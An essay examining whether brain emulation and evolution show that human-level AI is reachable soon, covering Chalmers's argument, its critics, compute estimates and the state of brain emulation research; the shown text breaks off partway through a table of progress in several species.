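# Do brain emulation and evolution show that human-level AI is reachable before long?

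## What the argument claims and where it came from

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. Two arguments for expecting such a system start from the fact that human intelligence already exists. According to the emulation argument, if the brain is a physical mechanism, a good enough computer model of it should behave as the brain does, and so should be intelligent. According to the evolutionary argument, natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and faster. People now usually discuss both arguments in the form the philosopher David Chalmers gave them in *The Singularity* (2010).

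Both arguments treat human intelligence as an existence proof, a case that shows something is possible because it has already happened. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of this reasoning in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), where he wrote that the examples of intelligence in nature "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order".

The claim that human-level AI is reachable "in short order" goes well beyond the existence proof. The Sun proves that fusion can release energy for billions of years, but nobody can work out from the Sun when a fusion power station will open. To get from "possible" to a date, or even to a century, one has to assume that people can do by engineering what nature did by other means, that they can finish in the time allowed, including discovering whatever ideas are still missing, and that they will want to.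 Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) note in *Whole Brain Emulation* that if a computer can in principle calculate anything a physical system can, then it could calculate what a brain does, but it would not follow that the calculation is feasible in practice.

Chalmers includes the timing in the premises of both arguments. In the emulation argument, he claims that we will be able to emulate a brain before long, and in the evolutionary argument, he claims that before long we can match what evolution did. The existence of brains doesn't show how soon we can do either, so the timing needs other support, such as the general record of scientific and technical progress.

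### Chalmers's terms

Chalmers asks only for a machine as intelligent as an average human. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, require a system that matches or exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. They doubt that any machine will merely equal humans in every field, except perhaps a close emulation of a human brain, because software already beats people in many fields. A machine that was excellent at mathematics but very bad at planning a journey might fail their test. It might still pass Chalmers's, depending on how its abilities were combined into a single score. Chalmers assumes, for simplicity, that some measure assigns every system an intelligence value. For readers who reject that assumption, he later recasts his wider argument in terms of particular abilities, such as programming.

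Chalmers also stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, where "behaviour" means a system's physical outputs. A system with the right outputs counts as intelligent whether or not it is conscious or understands anything. This lets him set aside philosophical objections about what might be missing inside a machine, but it also means that his conclusion has no bearing on whether the machine has a mind. He accepts this limitation because machines that behaved as if they were superintelligent would transform the world either way. His approach has a well-known precedent. The statistician I. J. Good recalled in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that Alan Turing had, for his own purposes, defined thinking as the ability to answer questions in a human-like way over a teleprinter.

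By "before long", Chalmers means "within centuries". Most enthusiasts at the time were talking about decades, and he deliberately chose the longer window to make his premise conservative. Shulman and Bostrom describe Moravec and Chalmers together as arguing that human-level AI is feasible within this century. That is fair to Moravec, who if anything expected it sooner, but Chalmers's argument commits him only to centuries, even though he personally thought a date before 2100 more likely than not.

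A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers calls a defeater "situational" if circumstances prevent the work, as when a nuclear war destroys the necessary technology, and "motivational" if people lack the will, as when they lose interest or ban the research because they think it is dangerous. He assumes that anyone who is able to do something, wants to enough, and finds circumstances reasonably favourable will do it. So "absent defeaters, there will be AI" means roughly the same as "we will become able to build AI". He does not count everything that might prevent AI as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be close to trivial.

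Chalmers himself points out a weakness in the argument: a shortage of resources might be an unfavourable circumstance, or it might mean that we never had the capacity. In 2010 he left this open and thought it mattered little, but his reply to critics, *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), lists resource limits among the situational defeaters. The distinction matters a good deal for a forecast. Suppose that emulating a brain took a computer so expensive that no country could ever pay for it. If the expense is a defeater, the conclusion stands even though no machine ever appears, but if it means that we lack the capacity, one of the premises is false. Anyone who wants a prediction from the argument should take the second, stricter reading and consider cost when judging whether we have the capacity.

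### Four routes, and two units

Neither argument settles how engineers would actually do it. Chalmers lists four routes and allows that there may be others:

- **Brain emulation** is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal processes at a chosen level of detail, for example neuron by neuron.
- **Artificial evolution** means breeding programs. A computer generates many variants, keeps those that do best at some task, varies them again, and carries on for a great many generations.
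- **Direct programming** means that people write the intelligent program by hand, with its rules and perhaps a large store of facts about the world.
- **Machine learning** means that people build an initial system and a learning algorithm, and the system then acquires its abilities from data or experience.

Chalmers doubted that direct programming would be the route that succeeded, but he did not rule out the other routes. The evolutionary argument does not require that engineers use artificial evolution. As Shulman and Bostrom observe, the fact that humans evolved implies that evolutionary search is one way to get intelligence, but it leaves open whether engineers have an easier way.

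Much of the dispute about timing comes down to counting cells and arithmetic. A neuron is a nerve cell, which receives signals from other cells and sends out signals of its own, and a synapse is a junction at which one neuron passes a signal to another. A human brain has a little under 100 billion neurons and far more synapses. For computers, the usual unit is the FLOP, short for "floating-point operation": a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of work, as litres measure an amount of water. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measure how fast a machine does the work, as litres per second measure the flow from a tap. (Many authors, Shulman and Bostrom among them, write "FLOPS" for the rate, which invites confusion.)

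Shulman and Bostrom give about 1,000 FLOP/s as the computing speed needed to run an extremely simple model of one neuron at its natural speed. A brain of 100 billion neurons would therefore need 100 trillion, or 10^14, FLOP/s. Simulating one day (86,400 seconds) of this very crude brain would take about 9 × 10^18 FLOP on any machine, but a faster machine would finish sooner. Japan's K computer, the most powerful in the world when Shulman and Bostrom were writing, managed about 10^16 FLOP/s and would finish in roughly 14 minutes. A machine running at 10^12 FLOP/s would need 100 days.

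The example only illustrates the units. A model that realistically captures a neuron's electrical behaviour needs 1.2 million FLOP/s, which multiplies the total computation by 1,200. How much realism an emulation needs is a separate question.

### How the argument developed

Good had a version of the evolutionary idea in 1962. He wrote that a baby is a very complicated device that took billions of years to evolve, but that only a million of those years were spent on the human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby would then cost many times more than the lizard, and a baby Newton only slightly more than a baby. This reasoning assumes that steps that took evolution longer are also harder for engineers, which is far from obvious. Good guessed 1978 for the date. He added that his expectations might be wrong and that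 machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet against one.

Three years later, Good published the essay he is best known for, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good foresaw an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both, and he expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He now expected the machine by 2000.

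In a 1976 essay, Moravec turned the existence proof into an argument about computing power. He pointed out that intelligence had evolved separately in vertebrates and in molluscs such as the octopus, and suggested that it might therefore be easier to build than people assumed. He attributed AI's disappointing progress to computers being about a million times less powerful than animal nervous systems, and thought electronics could close the gap in a decade.

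John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, read the essay that same month and was not convinced. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that existing ideas in AI would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He believed that the computers of 1976 could already reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough, though he allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase. Both men thought human-level AI was possible, but they disagreed about whether the main shortage was of computing power or ideas. The existence proof could not settle this disagreement, because the octopus is equally good evidence on either view.

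The predicted dates kept moving later. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines with the power of a brain in the 2020s. That is some four decades later than the date predicted in the 1976 forecast, though the earlier forecast was not about cheap machines. Both rest on the same living examples.

Work on emulation became more practical in May 2007, when the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford held a two-day workshop for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. The workshop led to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which sets out what an emulation would require and what remains uncertain. They called it a first draft and left out most of the philosophy. Emulation appealed to them partly because it has a well-defined goal, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI in general still had to go. They also distinguished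 emulation, which mimics the internal causal process that produces a system's results, from simulation, which mimics only the outward results. Chalmers adopted the term "emulation" from them.

Chalmers had met the idea of an intelligence explosion as a graduate student in the early 1990s. He spoke on it at the Singularity Summit in New York in 2009 and published his article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* the next year. His method was to write everything out as premises and conclusions, so that anyone who rejected a conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Human-level AI comes in as the opening premise of a longer argument, which runs roughly like this:

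1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, then soon after (within decades), absent defeaters, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The conclusion is that superintelligence will arrive before too long, absent defeaters. The emulation and evolutionary arguments support only premise 1, so the later premises need separate evidence. Someone could accept premise 1 and reject the others, and Chalmers himself gives a reason why they might. Past a certain point, improving a brain emulation makes it more faithful to the original, not more intelligent, so emulation alone does not clearly lead beyond the human level. Conversely, showing that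 self-improving machines would run into diminishing returns would weaken premise 3 but not the case for human-level AI.

The article drew an unusually large response. The symposium that followed, guest-edited by Uziel Awret (*Introduction*, 2012), gathered twenty-six commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, a physicist, a neuroscientist, an economist and others. By Chalmers's count, about four were wholeheartedly in favour of the view that an intelligence explosion is likely, about eleven leaned that way or were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were thoroughly sceptical. He complained that only three of the seven firm sceptics engaged with his arguments in any detail. The count covers opinion on the explosion, so it is a poor guide to what the contributors thought of premise 1.

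Shulman and Bostrom's paper was one of the 26, and it probably did the most to change how Chalmers ranked his two arguments. They objected that every intelligent species will find that evolution produced it, however rarely that happens, so our own case might be a fluke. Chalmers had some sympathy with their ways of answering the objection. But because of this worry and a separate one about the complexity of evolutionary history, he decided to rely mainly on the emulation argument and give the evolutionary argument a secondary role, pointing out that one sound argument for the premise is enough.

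## The emulation argument, premise by premise

Chalmers sets out the emulation argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

The conclusion follows from the premises, given how he defines defeaters, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. We can call the premises the machine premise, the capacity premise and the intelligence premise.

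Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. He thinks the brain is a machine because every other organ in the body appears to be one. He supports the capacity premise with two arguments. The first, from physics, is that a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating them closely enough would emulate any machine. The second, from history, is that scientists keep learning more about biological machines and getting better at simulating them, with no apparent limit. The intelligence premise is nearly true by definition, because an emulation approximately reproduces a brain's patterns of behaviour and Chalmers judges intelligence by behaviour.

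### Is the brain a machine?

The premise that the brain is a machine doesn't imply that anyone designed the brain or that it runs a program as a laptop does. The philosopher John Searle denies that a computer could have a mind just by running a program, yet Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes him as calling our bodies and brains machines.

Some people who reject the argument accept this premise. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers speak on the subject in 2009 and attacked the talk on his blog, Rationally Speaking. He agreed that intelligence results from activity in a physical brain, but he doubted that it is algorithmic in the way computer programs are. His evidence was that computers already far exceeded the human mind in power and speed but were still nowhere near intelligent. That is evidence that computing power isn't enough, and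 Chalmers agreed, since he thought the main bottleneck was software. But an emulation needs only a model of the brain's parts that is accurate enough to reproduce the behaviour of the whole, so nobody has to find an algorithm for intelligence to build one.

Cartesian dualists do reject the machine premise, or at least deny that machinery fully explains behaviour. They hold, following René Descartes, that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain and changes what the body does, so a model of the brain's physical parts would leave out one of the causes of behaviour. Chalmers thinks this is perhaps the most important objection left once he has dealt with the others. He has some sympathy with dualism himself, but of a kind that needn't conflict with the argument. Someone can hold that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts and still accept that physical processes account for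 everything people say and do.

Chalmers gives two replies. There is little evidence for nonphysical causes in the brain, and even if consciousness does help to cause behaviour, there is little reason to think that a model couldn't reproduce its contribution. A thought experiment he first published in 1990, and recalls in his reply to critics, helps with both points. In it, creatures live in a simulated world, but its designers run their minds as separate processes, outside the physics of that world. If the creatures looked inside one another's heads, they would find no brain driving their behaviour, and they would reasonably become Cartesian dualists. We do find a brain, and injuries to it change how people think. The example also shows that a mind outside the physics of its world need not be impossible to emulate, because the creatures' minds run on a computer. Still, Chalmers did not regard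 the question as completely settled while so little was known about the brain and consciousness, and that seems right to me.

### Gödel's theorem and the limits of computation

Other critics accept that the brain is a natural object but deny that any computer could match it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1994 both based their arguments on a theorem by Kurt Gödel. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for proving things from them. Gödel showed that for any formal system rich enough to express arithmetic, one can write a sentence, G, which in effect states that the system cannot prove G. If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

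Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, explains how Lucas and Penrose draw a conclusion about minds from this. They claim that for any such system, a human can come to know that its sentence G is true. A formal system can know things only by proving them, and it cannot prove its own G. They conclude that for every formal system there is something humans can know and the system can't, so no human mind is equivalent to any formal system.

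Simon thinks the doubtful step is the claim that humans can always come to know that G is true. G is true only if the system is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including G. To know that G is true, a person would therefore have to know that the system is consistent. That may be possible for a short list of axioms about numbers, but it is much less plausible for a formal system complicated enough to capture everything a human brain can work out. In that case, a person can show only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can prove that too.

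The objection also has little to do with the kind of intelligence Chalmers asks for. An average human has never assessed a Gödel sentence, so a machine unable to assess one could still equal an average human at everything the human does.

Chalmers rejects the Gödel arguments, but his reply doesn't depend on that. He points out that human-level AI need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. Penrose thinks the brain is a mechanical system that uses quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If brains can use such processes, perhaps artificial devices can too.

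This reply defends the possibility of human-level AI but somewhat weakens the forecast. A device that exploited unknown quantum effects would be a new kind of machine, so past progress in computing would be of very little help in predicting when anyone could build it. If Penrose were right, the machine premise would still hold, but the capacity premise would lose much of its support.

The same is true of Chalmers's answer to Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher who contributed to the 2012 symposium. Bringsjord's objection uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can calculate anything an ordinary computer can. Turing machines have limits. For example, none can work out for every program whether it will ever stop. Bringsjord held that humans exceed these limits but AI cannot, so AI cannot reach the human level. He also argued that a system bound by these limits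 could never create one that exceeds them, so ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence.

Chalmers replies that Bringsjord's article gave no argument for placing humans above the Turing level, and that Bringsjord had relied on Gödelian reasoning elsewhere. If humans are above that level and are natural systems, then nature must contain processes that no Turing machine can compute, and engineers might use them. The mathematics rules out a Turing-level machine creating a higher-level system only if the machine is limited to internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. A machine that could manipulate physical materials might assemble one. Chalmers adds that computational class is a poor measure of intelligence, because mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all be at the Turing level.

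### Can a computer model the brain well enough?

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI in the 1960s, argued that human skill does not consist of following rules. A good carpenter can feel that a joint is wrong without consulting a rule. Chalmers replies that Dreyfus's target is the idea that the brain manipulates symbols according to rules, and that Dreyfus could accept that the brain is another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple neuron-like units. A computer model of the carpenter's brain would follow rules about voltages and chemicals, not about joints. The brain itself needn't use those rules, just as a storm doesn't use the rules about air pressure in a weather model. Dreyfus's objection is serious for people who want to write an intelligent program by hand, but it does little to weaken the case for emulation.

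Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, objected that the brain may be too complex for anyone to emulate before long. He also suggested that making an exact copy of a human being might require repeating the history of the universe. Chalmers replies that an emulation only has to approximate how the important parts of the cognitive system work, to within something like the brain's own background noise. It would then do something the person *might* have done in a given situation, though perhaps not exactly what the person *would* have done. His argument also allows a generous window of time, and he estimates that a few centuries should be enough.

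In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. If they are right, no amount of time would be enough. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them operate inside a computer. The 2025 book is a second edition with the same core argument as the first, so reviewers' criticisms of the 2022 edition are still relevant.

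By a complex system, Landgrebe and Smith mean something quite specific. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features they give:

- The system's boundaries and elements change over time.
- Different kinds of element interact in different ways.
- Several basic physical forces act at once.
- Averaging over the system's possible states does not predict its path.
- An outside supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
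- The line between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- It is chaotic, so that small differences at the start can become large ones later.

The weather and the stock market are other examples of complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith contrast these with "logic systems", such as engineered devices, whose behaviour people can predict from physics and logic.

Chaos is the easiest of the seven to put into numbers. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately gains only about ten more days of useful prediction, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another ten days would require another thousandfold improvement, so further improvements soon become impractical.

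Simon grants, for the sake of argument, that brains are like this, but distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another thing of the same kind. Meteorologists can build a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes typically do, even though nobody can predict weeks ahead which houses a given hurricane will hit. Likewise, it may be impossible to build a model of one particular woman that makes every hard choice exactly as she would, but human-level AI requires only a system with human-level intelligence, and there are already billions of different examples of those. Simon points out that the same difficulty arises with artificial neural networks, which do run on computers. You can't reliably duplicate a particular network's decisions unless you know the exact strength of every connection.

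I think this is a good answer to the argument from chaos, though it leaves a gap.

 

Simon himself says that no one has yet shown that they can build a model of the right kind. Meteorologists can simulate hurricanes realistically because they know the relevant equations well and have checked their models against many storms. A brain modeller would need comparable knowledge of which features of a brain make it intelligent.

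Landgrebe and Smith also argue, more briefly, that whatever runs on a computer is a process in a logic system and so can only model a logic system. Simon objects that this confuses a model with what it represents. A flat map, for example, can represent a mountain. In his review, he also doubts that computers are as predictable as the argument assumes. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and the results can be so intricate that the only way to find out what happens is to run it. The parameters of a deep learning system change throughout training, and this process can be close to chaotic, while it is debatable how chaotic a healthy brain is.

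Rapaport, a computer scientist, questions Landgrebe and Smith's use of the word "impossible". They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, but known physical laws forbid perpetual motion. They also cite the proof that no program can always tell whether another will stop, but they offer no such proof about brains. Rapaport argues that they show only that current mathematical methods aren't enough to achieve human-level AI. To rule out future methods, Landgrebe and Smith say that the advance needed would be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and they appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

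Rapaport also accuses them of demanding perfection, which is only partly fair. They define an adequate model as one that is accurate enough for its purpose, so an approximate model can qualify. But he finds passages where they ask for much more. For example, they want self-driving cars to have the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, which no human driver has.

Rapaport's criticism defeats the claim that emulation is impossible in principle. But it gives Chalmers only limited support, because a practical obstacle can still last for centuries.

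### Simulable in principle, emulable in practice

The emulation argument is weakest at the capacity premise, because that premise is about what people will be able to do by a certain time, and the argument from physics is only about what the laws of nature allow.

Even the claim about the laws of nature is disputable. Some theorists hold that everything physical is computable, but Simon allows that they may be wrong, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can answer certain questions about dynamical systems. Even if a computer could simulate every atom in a brain to any desired accuracy, a rough calculation shows that little would follow about when human-level AI will arrive.

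A human brain contains around 10^26 atoms. Chemists who simulate molecules atom by atom typically advance the simulation by about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) at each step, so one second of brain activity would take 10^15 steps. Even with a single operation per atom per step, simulating that second would take 10^41 FLOP, which is 10^27 times as many as the very crude neuron model described earlier needs. Energy is also a problem. A conventional computer at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10^-21 joules for every bit of information it erases. If each operation erased just one bit, simulating the brain at its natural speed would take about 3 × 10^20 watts, more than a thousand times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Running the simulation more slowly would require less power but the same total energy.

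An exotic computer that erased almost no information might avoid the energy limit, but nobody could reasonably base a forecast on that, even one covering several centuries. The argument from physics applies just as well to a thunderstorm or a whole city, and it would be odd to conclude that people will be able to simulate every atom of a city before long.

In practice, then, the capacity premise requires some coarser level of description, perhaps neurons and synapses with a few facts about their chemistry, that is detailed enough to get the behaviour right and simple enough for people to measure and compute. Chalmers's remark about background noise assumes that such a level exists. That assumption may well be true, since brains keep working despite a good deal of random variation in their parts. But it is a claim about how brains work, and the general point that physics is computable does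 not support it.

The need for a shortcut also weakens one of the attractions of emulation. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected in the symposium that designing a system more intelligent than humans would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answered that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI without much theoretical understanding, and that the theory could come later, from experimenting on the emulation. His answer is most plausible for a simulation that includes everything, but that would take more computing power than anyone has. To leave things out safely, modellers need to know what doesn't matter, or else try many versions and see which ones behave properly. Either approach requires more than copying the brain, though still much less than a full theory of the mind.

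The remaining argument is from history. Progress in neuroscience and computing is evidence that modellers will get closer to a working emulation, but we can't use it to estimate when they will get there unless we also know how much detail the emulation must contain.

### Would an emulation be intelligent?

Searle and the philosopher Ned Block both held that a system could behave exactly like an intelligent person and have no mind at all. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are good, but he doesn't understand them. In a variant closer to emulation, the man works the valves in a system of water pipes that matches the synapses in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation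 up to a certain length and converses just by looking up what to say next.

Chalmers avoids both objections by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour. Even if Searle is right about the water pipes, they still produce the right answers, which is all the definition requires. Chalmers also believes that a system with the same internal computational structure and outputs as a brain would share the important inner aspects of its mind, but his conclusion doesn't depend on this.

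Under this definition, Block's machine would count as intelligent within the limits of its stored conversations, although most people would say it isn't thinking. This matters little in practice, because the machine's lookup table would be far too large to build, and an emulation works nothing like it. A more serious limitation is that the argument doesn't settle whether an emulation would have a mind, or be the same person as the original.

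Chalmers sometimes seems to claim more than the definition allows. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that AI would lack understanding, which she considered crucial to human intelligence. Chalmers replied that one could equate intelligence with understanding and the argument would still work. But if "understanding" means more than behaving as though one understands, Searle's objection applies again. Chalmers would then have to rely on his further belief that the right internal structure is enough for understanding.

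A behavioural definition also leaves open which behaviour counts, and people can disagree about that even for systems that already exist. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), drew attention to an article in which the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues from machine learning theory and linguistics, argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, already do. If LLMs also meet Chalmers's standard, his conclusion has already come true without anyone emulating a brain.

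Two other contributors to the symposium thought that AI would leave out something essential that lies beyond the brain. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen emphasised the body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn emphasised culture. Chalmers replied that engineers could supply both. They could put the AI in a robot body among other intelligent beings, or simulate the body and its physical and cultural surroundings along with the brain. He accepted that this might take more resources than simulating a brain alone. Heylighen also argued that a lack of values would hold AI back, because values depend on a rich environment. Chalmers replied that an AI in a rich environment wouldn't have this problem.

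These answers work as a matter of principle, but they change what people have to build. Two imaginary cases show how much.

### A frozen brain and an emulated newborn

Suppose engineers scan an adult's brain and build a model in which every neuron fires correctly but no synapse ever changes. The model keeps the knowledge and skills stored in the connections at the time of the scan, but it can't learn anything lasting.

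The frozen model might do quite well for a few minutes. Henry Molaison, who lost most of his ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, could still hold a conversation and score normally on intelligence tests. The model would be worse off than he was, because he could still learn some new physical skills, and because even a short train of thought may depend on rapid changes at synapses. But even if it passed every test that lasts ten minutes, it couldn't learn a new job or remember on Tuesday what someone told it on Monday, as an average human can.

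Whether this is a counterexample to the intelligence premise depends on what counts as emulating a brain. If the frozen model counts, then people could emulate a brain without getting human-level AI, and the premise is false. If it doesn't count, because it fails to reproduce the brain's dispositions to learn, then it isn't a counterexample, but the capacity premise now requires a model of how synapses change as well as of how neurons fire. Chalmers's definitions support the second reading, as does his reply to Greenfield, who had argued that the constant adaptation of neurons would make it very difficult to transfer a mind to a computer. Chalmers agreed that a simulation would have to include the adaptation and the chemistry behind it, but called the extra detail a difference in degree rather than in kind. Even if he is right, the amount of extra detail affects how long emulation will take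 to achieve.

If engineers perfectly emulated a newborn's brain, including its capacity to learn, and ran it with no body and no one to raise it, they would have emulated a human brain by any standard. The system would send out the signals for crying and sucking, but it would be nowhere near as intelligent as an average adult. Its disposition to become intelligent if someone raises it is not enough for human-level intelligence, because every newborn would then already count as having the intelligence of an adult, and the term would no longer be useful as a standard for AI.

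The intelligence premise therefore has to be about a mature brain, or about an immature one together with an upbringing. A mature brain already carries the effects of its upbringing in its connections, so a good enough scan would capture them. The emulation would still need a real or simulated body to provide sensory signals and turn its outputs into speech or movement. If the emulation were of a newborn's brain, engineers could give it a robot body and human carers, and wait perhaps two decades for it to grow up. If they ran it ten times faster to save time, human carers couldn't keep up, so the carers would have to be simulated too. To bring up a child, those simulated carers would have to be close to human-level AI themselves.

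Two decades hardly matter to an argument that allows centuries, though they would matter a great deal to anyone predicting human-level AI within a few decades. Starting with a newborn would spare engineers from reading an adult's memories and skills out of a scan, but the modelling would still be hard. The model would have to get learning and growth right over many years, because a newborn whose synapses couldn't change would never develop into an adult.

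## What a brain emulation needs and how far the work has come

To emulate a brain, neuroscientists have to map its structure, record what its neurons do while the animal is alive, and build and run a computer model that fits both. They have made a lot of progress on all three tasks since Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008, but nobody has completed all three for any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons.

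The fullest recent survey of the field is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. Some of those people have a stake in its success, including Philip Shiu, one of the survey's five authors. According to the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, he owns equity in Eon Systems, a company that wants to emulate brains.

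### Mapping, recording and modelling

A connectome is a map of neurons and the synapses that join them. To make one, neuroscientists chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two neurons into one, so people have to check its work. Maximilian Schons says in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025) that checking takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can easily take 40 hours for a complicated mouse neuron.

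A dead brain shows which neurons connect but not what they do, so researchers have to record neurons' activity in living animals. In calcium imaging, they engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the neuron is active, and film the brain through a microscope. They can film about a million mouse neurons at once, but calcium imaging usually captures only 1 to 30 frames per second. That is often too slow to detect individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which most neurons signal. Electrodes can time a spike to the millisecond, but they record only hundreds or a few thousand neurons. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time.

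In a later essay, *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons assumes that a complete recording would take 200 readings per second from every neuron. That comes to 14 billion readings per second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. The largest optical recordings capture about 20 million (a million neurons, 20 times per second), which falls short by a factor of 700 for the mouse and 860,000 for the human. On current trends, Schons expects complete mouse recordings to be decades away and human ones centuries away, if they are possible at all.

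To build the model, researchers give each neuron an equation that determines when it fires. A simple and popular version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Each incoming spike pushes the cell's voltage up or down, the voltage drains back towards its resting level between spikes, and the cell fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. If each input adds 1 millivolt and the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, seven inputs that arrive together will make the cell fire. The same seven spread over a second probably won't, because most of the voltage will have drained away.

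More realistic models divide the neuron into compartments and track the channels that let charged atoms through its membrane. Each added detail means more numbers to measure or estimate, and a detailed model of a single neuron can easily have 50,000 of them, according to Schons.

### How much detail is enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum effects. For most levels, they also estimate how fast a computer would have to be to run a human brain at its natural speed. These are some of their estimates:

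| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking neural network | Each neuron's spikes and the state of its synapses | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages and ion channels in each part of the neuron | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 |
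| Single molecules | The behaviour of individual molecules | 10^43 |

In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need detail somewhere between the spiking and metabolome levels. They agreed only loosely, because the computing demands at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of ten million.

Zanichelli and colleagues don't try to say how much detail is enough. Instead, they set out the least that a model needs before it counts as an emulation at all:

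- It includes approximately all the brain's neurons. (The report sets the threshold at 90%, and the website at 95%.)
- An accurate connectome, at the level of individual synapses, constrains its wiring.
- It distinguishes diverse types of cell.
- Its neurons are at least point neurons, which treat the whole cell as a single unit, as the leaky integrate-and-fire model does.
- It runs on the timescale of spikes.

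A model can meet all five conditions and still match the animal poorly. The conditions also don't require synapses to change, so even the frozen brain described earlier could meet them. In his guide, Schons uses a stricter working definition, which no existing model meets. It adds the growth and pruning of connections, neurons with several compartments, non-neuronal cells, interacting chemical signals and a virtual body.

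Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain would need about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The speed is a very rough estimate, ten times what Sandberg and Bostrom gave for spiking neurons. For a mouse brain, the website gives 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s, but the report gives only about 10^14, 50 to 100 times less. The report bases its figure on 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron. If human neurons needed the same, a human brain would take 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

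On any of these figures, speed is not the main obstacle. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 20,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and AI companies already run larger clusters. But the chips would spend most of their time moving data instead of calculating, so the simulation would still run slowly. If an emulation had to include the metabolome, it would need a million times more than 10^19 FLOP/s by the 2008 estimate, and speed would be a serious problem.

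### Progress in five species

Researchers have finished different parts of the work in different animals. The table below uses figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons's guide.

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Neurons recorded at once | What models have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for about ten individuals | About 50% | Crawled towards a chemical |
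| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | 70–80% | Held position in a current |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, for one female and one male | About 1% | Reproduced feeding and grooming circuits |
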